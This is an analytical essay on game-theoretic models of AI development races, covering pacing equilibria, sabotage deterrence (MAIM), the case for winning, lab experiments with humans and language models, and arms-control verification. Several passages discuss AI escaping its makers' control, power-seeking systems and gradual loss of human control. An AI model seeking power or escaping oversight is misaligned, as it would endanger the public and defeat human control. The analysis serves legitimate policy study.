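This break-even point shows which outcome the firms would choose if they could choose together. It does not show whether each would stick to it. The main theorem in Fudenberg and Koh's paper answers that question with two cutoffs, and with a constant hazard they are

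(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

Below the lower cutoff only racing is an equilibrium, between the two both are, and above the upper one only pacing is. (If the hazard grows with distance, the theorem uses the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.)

In the example, the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, the same as the break-even point. They match because a firm that is level with its rival sets the frontier by itself when it starts to race. It faces the same danger as if both raced, and its rival can at best keep up, so no threat can make it earn less than it would in a joint race. If a joint race is worth more than joint pacing, each firm will therefore leave the safe pace.

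The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.15, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 10 per cent a year. Suppose a leader's rival will race regardless. By racing too, the leader adds (1 − *g*)α to the growth of its profits and takes on the hazard λ, so racing is the better reply as long as λ is below (1 − *g*)α. The rival's progress costs the leader the same whether or not the leader races, so β does not affect the cutoff.

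So between 2.5 and 10 per cent a year, each firm races if it expects the other to race and paces if it expects the other to pace, as in a stag hunt that continues indefinitely. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that waits for its rival and then has to race again gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing all along. Waiting lowers its payoff by only about 1.5 per cent, but a leader that expects no lasting restraint in return will still choose to race.

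The table applies their formulas to the example. Joint pacing from the threshold is worth 13.3 in every row.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 14.3 | Racing only | None |
| 3% | 26% | 12.5 | Both | 1.2 years |
| 5% | 39% | 10.0 | Both | 4.6 years |
| 12% | 70% | 5.9 | Pacing only | 8.6 years |

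The last column covers firms that are level with each other and already above the safety threshold. They would have to stop until safety caught up, and in the meantime their profits would stay flat and the danger would remain. If catching up took longer than the time shown, they would do better to keep racing. So even firms following the pacing strategy would race when safety is far enough behind. Someone who thinks alignment research (the work of making AI do what its makers intend) is a decade behind capabilities should not expect firms like these to wait for it.

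In the top row, the firms race despite an 18 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Racing serves their interests because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the wider losses would pace more readily. At this level of hazard, purely commercial firms have nothing to gain from coordinating, although everybody else might very much want a common rule.

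Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 2.5 and 10 per cent to 1 and 4 per cent. A harsher threat, to race forever if either firm stops pacing, does not make permanent pacing easier to sustain when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. It still requires that pacing pays more than racing, the same condition as before. Firms can also cooperate in unsafe ways. Under some conditions, both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

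### When a rival can hide its progress

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately, but real companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. The new capability stays hidden from the rival, and brings neither profit nor danger, until deployment.

If a firm secretly abandons pacing, it now has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* by the time its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on. Whatever the lag, pacing fails below the lower cutoff and can survive above the upper one. Between the two, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest lag pacing can survive is about 11 months at a hazard of 3 per cent and 4.7 years at 5 per cent. If profits depended less on beating the rival (α of 0.08 and β of 0.03, which leaves net growth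 at 5 per cent), the limit at a 3 per cent hazard would rise to more than five years. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when rivalry is fierce and the danger is only moderate.

Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest "embedded evaluators", outside testers who follow a company's research from within, and name the testing organisation METR as a candidate.

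This seems to contradict the older finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but the models differ in whether rivals can respond to each other. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot later reward a rival's caution or respond to its recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond, so a firm has less to gain from sprinting if it knows its rival will see the sprint and join it.

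The kind of information also matters. In the older models of AI races, teams learn how strong their rivals are, but to sustain pacing a firm mainly needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the pace. An inspector could perhaps confirm that without publishing how capable the rival's best AI system is. This would deter cheating while revealing less about how close the race is.

Seeing a rival speed up is useful only if there is still time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line, and the firm that falls behind stays in business. If the first successful system decided the outcome, a firm might detect that its rival was speeding up too late for its response to matter.

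### The suicide region

In such a race, according to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, even an enormous shared catastrophe would not hold anybody back. Two states can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability π the system is aligned and worth *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state *D*, whoever caused it. The state that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

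deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

For example, suppose the prize is 10, the cost of deployment is 1, the cost of catastrophe is 50 and the chance of alignment is 80 per cent, with no prize for second place. Deploying first is worth 8 − 10 − 1 = −3, and coming second is worth −10. A state that sees only these two options deploys, even though it expects a loss. If the cost of catastrophe doubles, the payoffs fall to −13 and −20, and the state still deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which a state deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 1.25 to 13.75, and doubling the cost of catastrophe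 raises the upper limit to 26.25.

A third possibility is that nobody deploys. In the example, each state would then get 0, which is better than −3. A state would therefore wait if it expected its rival to keep waiting as long as it did, and a larger catastrophe would give it more reason to wait. Waiting would also make the AGI safer, because in Tan's model the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research. Tan excludes mutual waiting by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival accelerates by default.

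The cancellation therefore comes from the belief that the rival is about to deploy. A shared catastrophe alone does not produce it, since the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model is also shared. But the belief could be correct, and a state that gets nothing for second place cannot undo the mistake of waiting if its rival goes ahead.

Tan considers a developer that thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 per cent. Being first is then worth an extra 0.1 × *D* to that developer, because it expects its system to be safer than the one it displaces. The more it fears catastrophe, the harder it races. This motive cannot arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the hazard there does not depend on whose system is at the frontier.

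In Tan's account, transparency can slow a race or speed it up. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from deployment, the leader can take its time. But near the end, a laggard that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan proposes to remove the motive for this by sharing the prize. In the example, second place would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize for the states to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Tan also considers a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To be enough on its own, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan acknowledges nobody could pay.

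### When waiting is worth something to a laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper from 2022 by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race with a finishing line in which states can choose to wait. In each period, two states see how well each understands a dangerous technology. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. Understanding grows by chance over time, through three levels, and a state at the highest level can deploy without any danger.

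A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces it by *e*, the degree of enmity, which is always less than 1. Both states would rather lose the race than share a disaster. If enmity is low enough, they can both wait to deploy until one of them has mastered the technology, and no disaster happens, even though they are racing for a single prize.

Restraint breaks down when the rivals are very hostile to each other and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with what it already has. The laggard then gambles, and the leader may also take more risk to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, the race can become safer, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version of its AI that it understands. A laggard that is hopelessly behind does not gamble, so helping it catch up only partway could be worse than not helping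 it.

Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several. They note that the gap between the best and worst equilibria is widest when the incentive to cut corners is moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects the other to do so. This closely resembles the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although the two models set up the race quite differently.

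The two papers differ on whether safety research encourages restraint. In one of Stafford and colleagues' calculations, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Just above 17 per cent, the laggard can hold back instead, so lowering the risk from just above that threshold to just below it makes a disaster more likely overall. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint because it raises the speed at which firms can advance with no danger at all, whereas the research Stafford and colleagues describe lowers the danger without removing it.

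Whether shared danger restrains rivals in a race depends on how permanent its outcome would be and on what each expects the other to do. If AI improves through many releases over several years, and the company in second place survives, a cautious developer can slow down, watch its rival, and speed up again if necessary. If one system will give its owner a decisive advantage, misjudging the rival even once may be fatal. Competitors could move from the first situation to the second within a few years, so early restraint may not last.

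### What people do in a laboratory race

In the models, players are assumed to weigh risks correctly and know how their rivals will reply. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests how people actually behave. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies, and the analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. An unsafe player also earned 2.4 in the round itself, against 0.6 for a safe rival. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the two players split if they were level.

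At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser faced no setback and kept its earnings from the rounds.

Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

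The design may partly explain the first of these results, because even at the highest risk, a small amount of cheating adds little risk and is very profitable. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who plays unsafe just once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. That player expects about 99 points, compared with 59 if both always play safe.

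The rival's last move did predict behaviour. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that each side's restraint depends on the other's, and it suggests that one side's unsafe move can lead the other to play unsafe too. But Domingos and Han found this pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, and they describe it as exploratory.

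The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when Domingos and Han left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of playing unsafe. Falling behind could plausibly make people reckless, and Stafford and colleagues give a reason to expect it, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it.

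### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the two-player race with seven language models and compared the results with the human data. It added no new human players, and it is not an independent check because Domingos and Han co-wrote it.

In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Human players varied widely, whereas most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. Similar averages can hide such differences. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but about half of its races matched none of the common patterns of play that Pham and colleagues identified.

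The models also responded to different things. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and on almost none when it was 90 per cent, following the risk level far more closely than people did. The best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices was the rival's last move, as it was for people, while for GPT-5-nano it was the model's own position in the race. In races with three to five players, the two OpenAI models did not play unsafe steadily more often as the number of competitors grew, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

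It is doubtful how much of this behaviour reflects strategy. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison. The models' play also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person, unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A real company's appetite for risk may well matter too, but in these games the experimenter wrote it into the prompt.

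Even the human experiment leaves out the feature the theory depends on. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to decide whether to hold back from a disaster that would also strike a rival. No group played without a competitor, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. The players were strangers who could not talk to each other, and each knew exactly how far the other had got. A company, by contrast, has a board, investors and employees who may resign, and a government has ministries that disagree and years in which to change its mind. The share of unsafe choices in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI company will skip a test. The experiment is more useful as a warning against assuming that higher risk alone will make competitors careful, since players barely reacted to the difference between 60 and 90 per cent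 but did react to what their rival had just done.

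## Winning the race or threatening the leader

Some strategists doubt that rivals will ever hold back together, so they propose ways to reach transformative AI without cooperation. One is for the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first and set the terms. Another is for states to threaten to sabotage any rival that comes too close to a decisive advantage.

### The case for winning

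Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for winning the AI race in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). Four months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Amodei called in September 2026 for the leading developers to slow down, but by then the idea of winning had spread well beyond the companies. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum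 note that the American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race.

Supporters present this as self-defence. They fear that an authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could dominate the world permanently and abolish free elections well beyond its borders. Many also doubt that an agreement would hold. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that a state could easily hide or falsify software and training data, and that inspectors would learn things useful for spying and cyberattacks. He therefore expects neither the United States nor China to accept limits on superintelligence. Ferguson is a technology investor who discloses stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, all of which could lose money in a slowdown.

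Even if no agreement is possible, racing is a good plan only under three conditions. The winner's advantage must be decisive, because otherwise a country could accept coming second. The leader must also keep its lead until it has that advantage. And since a fast race is dangerous, the leader must be able to use some of its lead time to work on safety.

### How AI could become a decisive advantage

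Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if it caused a sudden leap in military power and defeated nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has little reason to obey.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubts that even superintelligence could quickly defeat nuclear deterrence. He notes that a nuclear power can cut its command systems off from outside networks. An attacker might send swarms of miniature drones to block the missile launchers, but dozens of warheads would probably survive. He also distinguishes being able to defeat any adversary from being able to do so with negligible losses. A leader with only the first ability could decide that subduing China was not worth the risk to a few American cities.

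To gain military dominance, the leader in an AI race must also turn better AI into better weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends largely on having enough weapons, and AI cannot produce them quickly while robotics lags behind. Ferguson's figures on drones show how far a leader in AI can trail in weapons production. In December 2025 the US Defense Department planned to raise production of military drones to 300,000 by 2027. Ukraine was already making 10,000 to 20,000 a day by mid-2026, so the American target equals 15 to 30 days of Ukrainian production.

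In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety expect the advantage to come from superhuman AI scientists and engineers that could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else. They therefore think that counting existing weapons is the wrong way to measure it. The new weapons could make a stock of old drones irrelevant, but only if they need little testing and few new factories. Nobody has yet seen an AI system take a major weapon from idea to mass production, so any estimate of how long that would take is a guess.

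### What a lead of a few months is worth

Current estimates suggest that the lead is small. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI capabilities. In June 2026 Ferguson described China's AI industry as approaching parity with America's, though he gave no figure. Both judgements are broad, and countries with similar models can differ in their ability to use them. Delaney notes that China has less computing power, so it might be unable to compete even with the same models.

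A lead of a few months would mean little at the present pace of progress, but it could mean a great deal once AI did the research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has discussed doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. If the leader automated its research three months before the follower, it would make two and a half years' worth of progress in those months at the first rate, and 30 years' worth at the second. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's view that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage this way. A small gap today is therefore weak evidence that no decisive lead will open up later.

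This calculation assumes that the follower has to repeat all the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that following could take far fewer resources than leading. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, the leader needs more resources for each advance, while the follower can learn from what has already worked. The follower can also train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). Or it can steal the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. AI companies are at about level two or three on a common five-level security scale, and only the top level would keep out a determined attack by a leading state. A successful theft could erase the leader's advantage even if it amounted to 30 years' worth of progress rather than 30 months' worth.

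Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. A country whose best models are open keeps only its advantages in chips, data and skilled people. To gain a decisive lead, a country would therefore have to keep its most capable systems closed and well guarded, and their lead over the best open models would have to grow. Ferguson notes that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosts thousands of open models from many countries, and he expects second-tier powers to acquire significant AI weapons. Those weapons would make complete dominance harder, even if these powers remained far behind the leader.

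### Spending the lead on safety

Advocates of racing often describe a lead as a safety buffer, because a country that is well ahead can stop to fix problems without being overtaken. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, since its leader can take more precautions and still win when the runner-up is further behind.

But racing shortens the time for safety research before it produces any lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Suppose development would take four years at a cautious pace and two in a race, and the winner finishes six months ahead. Even if the winner uses its whole lead for safety research, researchers will have had two and a half years instead of four.

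The last six months may be more useful for safety research than the earlier years, if that research does depend on very capable systems. But the leader would have to stop just when continuing looks most rewarding. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share.

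### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman set aside most of these doubts. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments know it, and they argue that a race would then be self-defeating.

Katzke and Futerman expect that a rival would consider war before accepting defeat. A nuclear power about to lose its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the war would stay limited. They see three ways for the United States to avoid this.

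- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. This would be hard, because a project on that scale needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many people.
- Its rivals might believe they could still win. But they would believe this only in a very close race, in which the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

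Spying does not solve the problem. The United States cannot keep its lead if China can steal the American models, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal them.

The United States could finish the race anyway and still be in danger. An AI system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the American one if its makers lost control of it. The sudden leap in AI capability that makes the advantage decisive would also leave them little time to find better methods of control. Even if they kept control, the few people who had it could overpower their own government, and the country could lose the liberal democracy it had raced to protect.

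The logic is strong, but it does not show how large these dangers are. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States should build. Now add a chance *w* that building starts an equally disastrous war. The United States avoids both disasters with probability 0.9 × (1 − *w*), so building is worse than holding back when

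1 − 0.9 × (1 − *w*) > 0.2

which is true once *w* is above 11 per cent. Someone who puts the risk of war at 5 per cent can accept the whole argument and still prefer to race. But an agreement would also change the answer. If it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, the United States should hold back even with no risk of war.

### If the advantage is large but not decisive

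The argument is weaker if the winner would gain less. A country whose nuclear deterrent still works can survive coming second, so it has much less reason to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the other nations could resist the leader together and might eventually catch up. Slower progress would also give researchers longer to learn how to control each system, and a system that escaped control would be less able to defeat an army.

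The danger to democracy at home is more plausible, because courts, legislatures and opposition parties have no nuclear weapons. AI too weak to subdue China might still be strong enough to help a president or a company seize power in the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe catastrophes that don't require a dominant AI. Competing companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI until people had lost control, or a series of disruptions might together cause a collapse.

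A smaller advantage also makes winning less valuable. In the earlier example, based on Abraham and colleagues' inequality, a country gained 2 by being the only one to accelerate, so a shared harm of 3 would make mutual restraint stable. If second place is worth 6 instead of 2 because the loser keeps its independence, the gain falls to 1. Restraint remains stable if the shared harm falls to 1.5, but not if it falls to 0.5, which could happen if most of the harm came from the risk of war.

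Racing for a large advantage can therefore make sense even when racing for a decisive one would be self-defeating. But a rival has to judge in advance which kind of advantage the leader will gain. If Chinese leaders expect American AI to undermine their nuclear deterrent, they have a reason to attack even if they are wrong. Public talk of permanent military superiority makes that mistake more likely.

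### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat attacks on a leading AI project as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Their fear is much the same as Aschenbrenner's. As Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the first country with superintelligence could use it to build still better AI and strengthen its cyber forces, and so come to dominate the world. In their view, other countries would see this coming and sabotage the project. If every country expected that, none would openly try to get far ahead.

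They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM, it disables a dangerous project before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison leaves out the important fact that Iran had no nuclear weapons to fire back, whereas the United States and China both have them.

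Delaney distinguishes the prediction that great powers will sabotage each other's projects from the recommendation to make that situation stable, so that the United States and China can develop AI slowly under mutual threat. Critics have sometimes confused the two. To achieve this stability, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on steps of escalation, discuss which projects they would attack, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals take it as a bid for dominance. They hope states will later add formal verification.

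*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such a threat requires. A state must be able to see what its rival is doing, tell that rival clearly what would provoke an attack, and have the ability and the will to carry one out. Security at AI projects must also fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let a rival state watch and sabotage them.

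This conflicts directly with the plan to win. A country that wants to keep its lead should protect its model weights from foreign spies, but doing so may deny its rivals the access they need to disrupt its AI development, which MAIM depends on. According to Delaney, supporters of MAIM should put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of security. Supporters of racing should instead harden data centres, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation. A government that mixed the two approaches could alarm its rivals while leaving itself open to attack.

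### Seeing the danger in time

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are working on. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal understates how hard it would be for states to track each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their reply is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that a state could deter a project it could not see.

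Whether the threat works also depends on how fast AI advances. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that AI systems doing their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. Delaney also considers months to years likely, and points out that the threat works only if progress is slow enough for the rival to notice in time but too fast for it to keep up by copying. A rival that can keep up has no reason to attack.

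### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. That is sensible, because a small lead could grow quickly at that point. But a company can approach full autonomy gradually. Delaney adds that a country could enlarge its data centres and training runs in steps too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, and no enemy has tested how destructive it would have to be. Such an attack is easier to recognize than a dangerous advance in AI, because everyone would notice if the power grid went down, while a company's own managers may disagree about when their AI research has become fully autonomous.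 According to Ferguson, Anthropic was already worried by June 2026 that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement, but a foreign government could not tell from such a warning when to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect minor sabotage to serve as a warning where talks have failed. Elsewhere they argue that MAIM would work even if nobody knew who was behind an attack. Both can be true, but an attack that nobody can trace can't also serve as a warning. Training runs also fail because of faulty chips and bad code, and a government that mistakes sabotage for a fault learns nothing about what its rival will not tolerate.

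### Making the threat credible and limited

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised the most basic objection within days of the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, they argued that even a credible threat might not stop a determined country. The country would lose its project whether it gave it up or continued and was attacked, so it might as well try.

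A small calculation shows when this objection succeeds. Let *V* be the value of completing the project, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *K* any further harm the attack does. If giving up is worth nothing, going on is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qK*, and the threat deters only if

*q* > *V*/(*V* + *K*)

If sabotage destroys the project and does no other harm, *K* is zero and the threat deters only if the sabotage is certain to succeed. With *V* at 10 and *K* at 2.5, sabotage must succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. Raising *K* to 30 lowers this threshold to 25 per cent, but harm three times as great as the value of superintelligence could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

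Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer than a heavier attack. They would direct the threat at especially dangerous methods, above all fully autonomous AI research, and leave safer ways of developing AI alone. A country that backs down then keeps something. If the slower method is worth *W*, the threat deters when

*q* > (*V* − *W*)/(*V* + *K*)

If *V* is 10, *K* is 2.5 and *W* is 6, sabotage has to succeed only 32 per cent of the time. A limited threat can still work if the rival can tell safe research from dangerous research and leaves the safe research alone. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage is useful even if it does not deter, because it delays the project and forces its owner to spend money on defence.

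Critics also doubt that countries have the means to carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the three RAND critics, argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither country could strike as MAIM requires without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is vulnerable because its enormous data centres cannot easily be put underground, its computer security is weak and its chip supply chains are fragile. All three may be true now, but a country that expects sabotage can prepare for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that countries with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target by cyberattack, even in wartime. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a country that wanted to keep up the threat would have only missiles. It might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly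 believed that the most advanced system was being trained there.

Deterrence could also affect the AI itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that countries under constant threat would train systems to defeat a powerful enemy, which could encourage those systems to seek power. But they think a delay would also give researchers more time to prevent this, and they do not claim to know which effect would be larger.

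### How likely sabotage is to slow the leader

Delaney estimates the probability of this prediction for a race in which the United States leads China. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expects this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

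These probabilities are one researcher's judgements. If each were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent. The estimates also depend on one another, as Delaney recognises, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Even at 39 per cent, sabotage would probably not slow the race.

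Whether it should want sabotage to work is a separate question, which in Delaney's analysis depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the United States. Someone might accept a serious risk of war to get a long pause if they think safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without one, but they should not if they think the technical problem is nearly solved.

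Mueller later helped develop an alternative to both winning and sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. The superpowers steadied their nuclear rivalry in a similar way, by making it harder for either side to gain from striking first. A country that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or to attack. The strategy avoids disrupting American progress, so it would do little by itself to give safety researchers more time.

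## How racing makes an agreement harder to reach

An agreement to slow down would give safety researchers more time, and if the race is a stag hunt, both sides would prefer it to racing. But racing itself makes an agreement harder to reach. Mistrust, the usual explanation, can't be the whole explanation, because states that trusted each other would have little need for arms control.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

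A lead of a few months is worth little if a rival can copy the work behind it, so developers in a race hide what they are doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that this secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a developer is keeping an agreement, because a guarded data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a model the agreement forbids.

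Inspectors could check whether a state is complying, but states often refuse to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying without giving its rival a military advantage.

In their model, state B could arm and state A could respond by attacking or by arming too. In each period, arming costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ. A rewards B for complying and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating. The largest reward A can offer is *S*, which is everything the two states save by keeping the deal. Let *G* be what B gains from arming successfully, compared with what it gets once the deal has collapsed. Leaving out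 a small discount for time, B can be trusted to comply if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B would lose if A found out, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the attempt or because the new weapon exists. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating.

Suppose the matters in dispute are worth 100 in total. Without a deal, the resulting conflict is worth 65 to A and 15 to B, so *S* is 20. If B armed successfully, the conflict would be worth 75 to B, so *G* is 60, and *k* is 1. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, A must be able to detect an attempt at least 17 per cent of the time. If the chance is 20 per cent, A must be able to detect an attempt at least 44 per cent of the time. Spies and satellites might achieve the first detection rate but not the second.

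A needs B's cooperation to detect more arming, and what the inspectors learn improves A's prospects in a conflict. The deal must still give A more than it could get by attacking, and B more than it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. In the example, if arming succeeds 10 per cent of the time, a deal can survive as long as openness raises A's value of attacking from 65 to no more than about 80. If arming succeeds 20 per cent of the time, that limit drops to about 74. Faster arming therefore requires more inspection but reduces how much B can safely allow.

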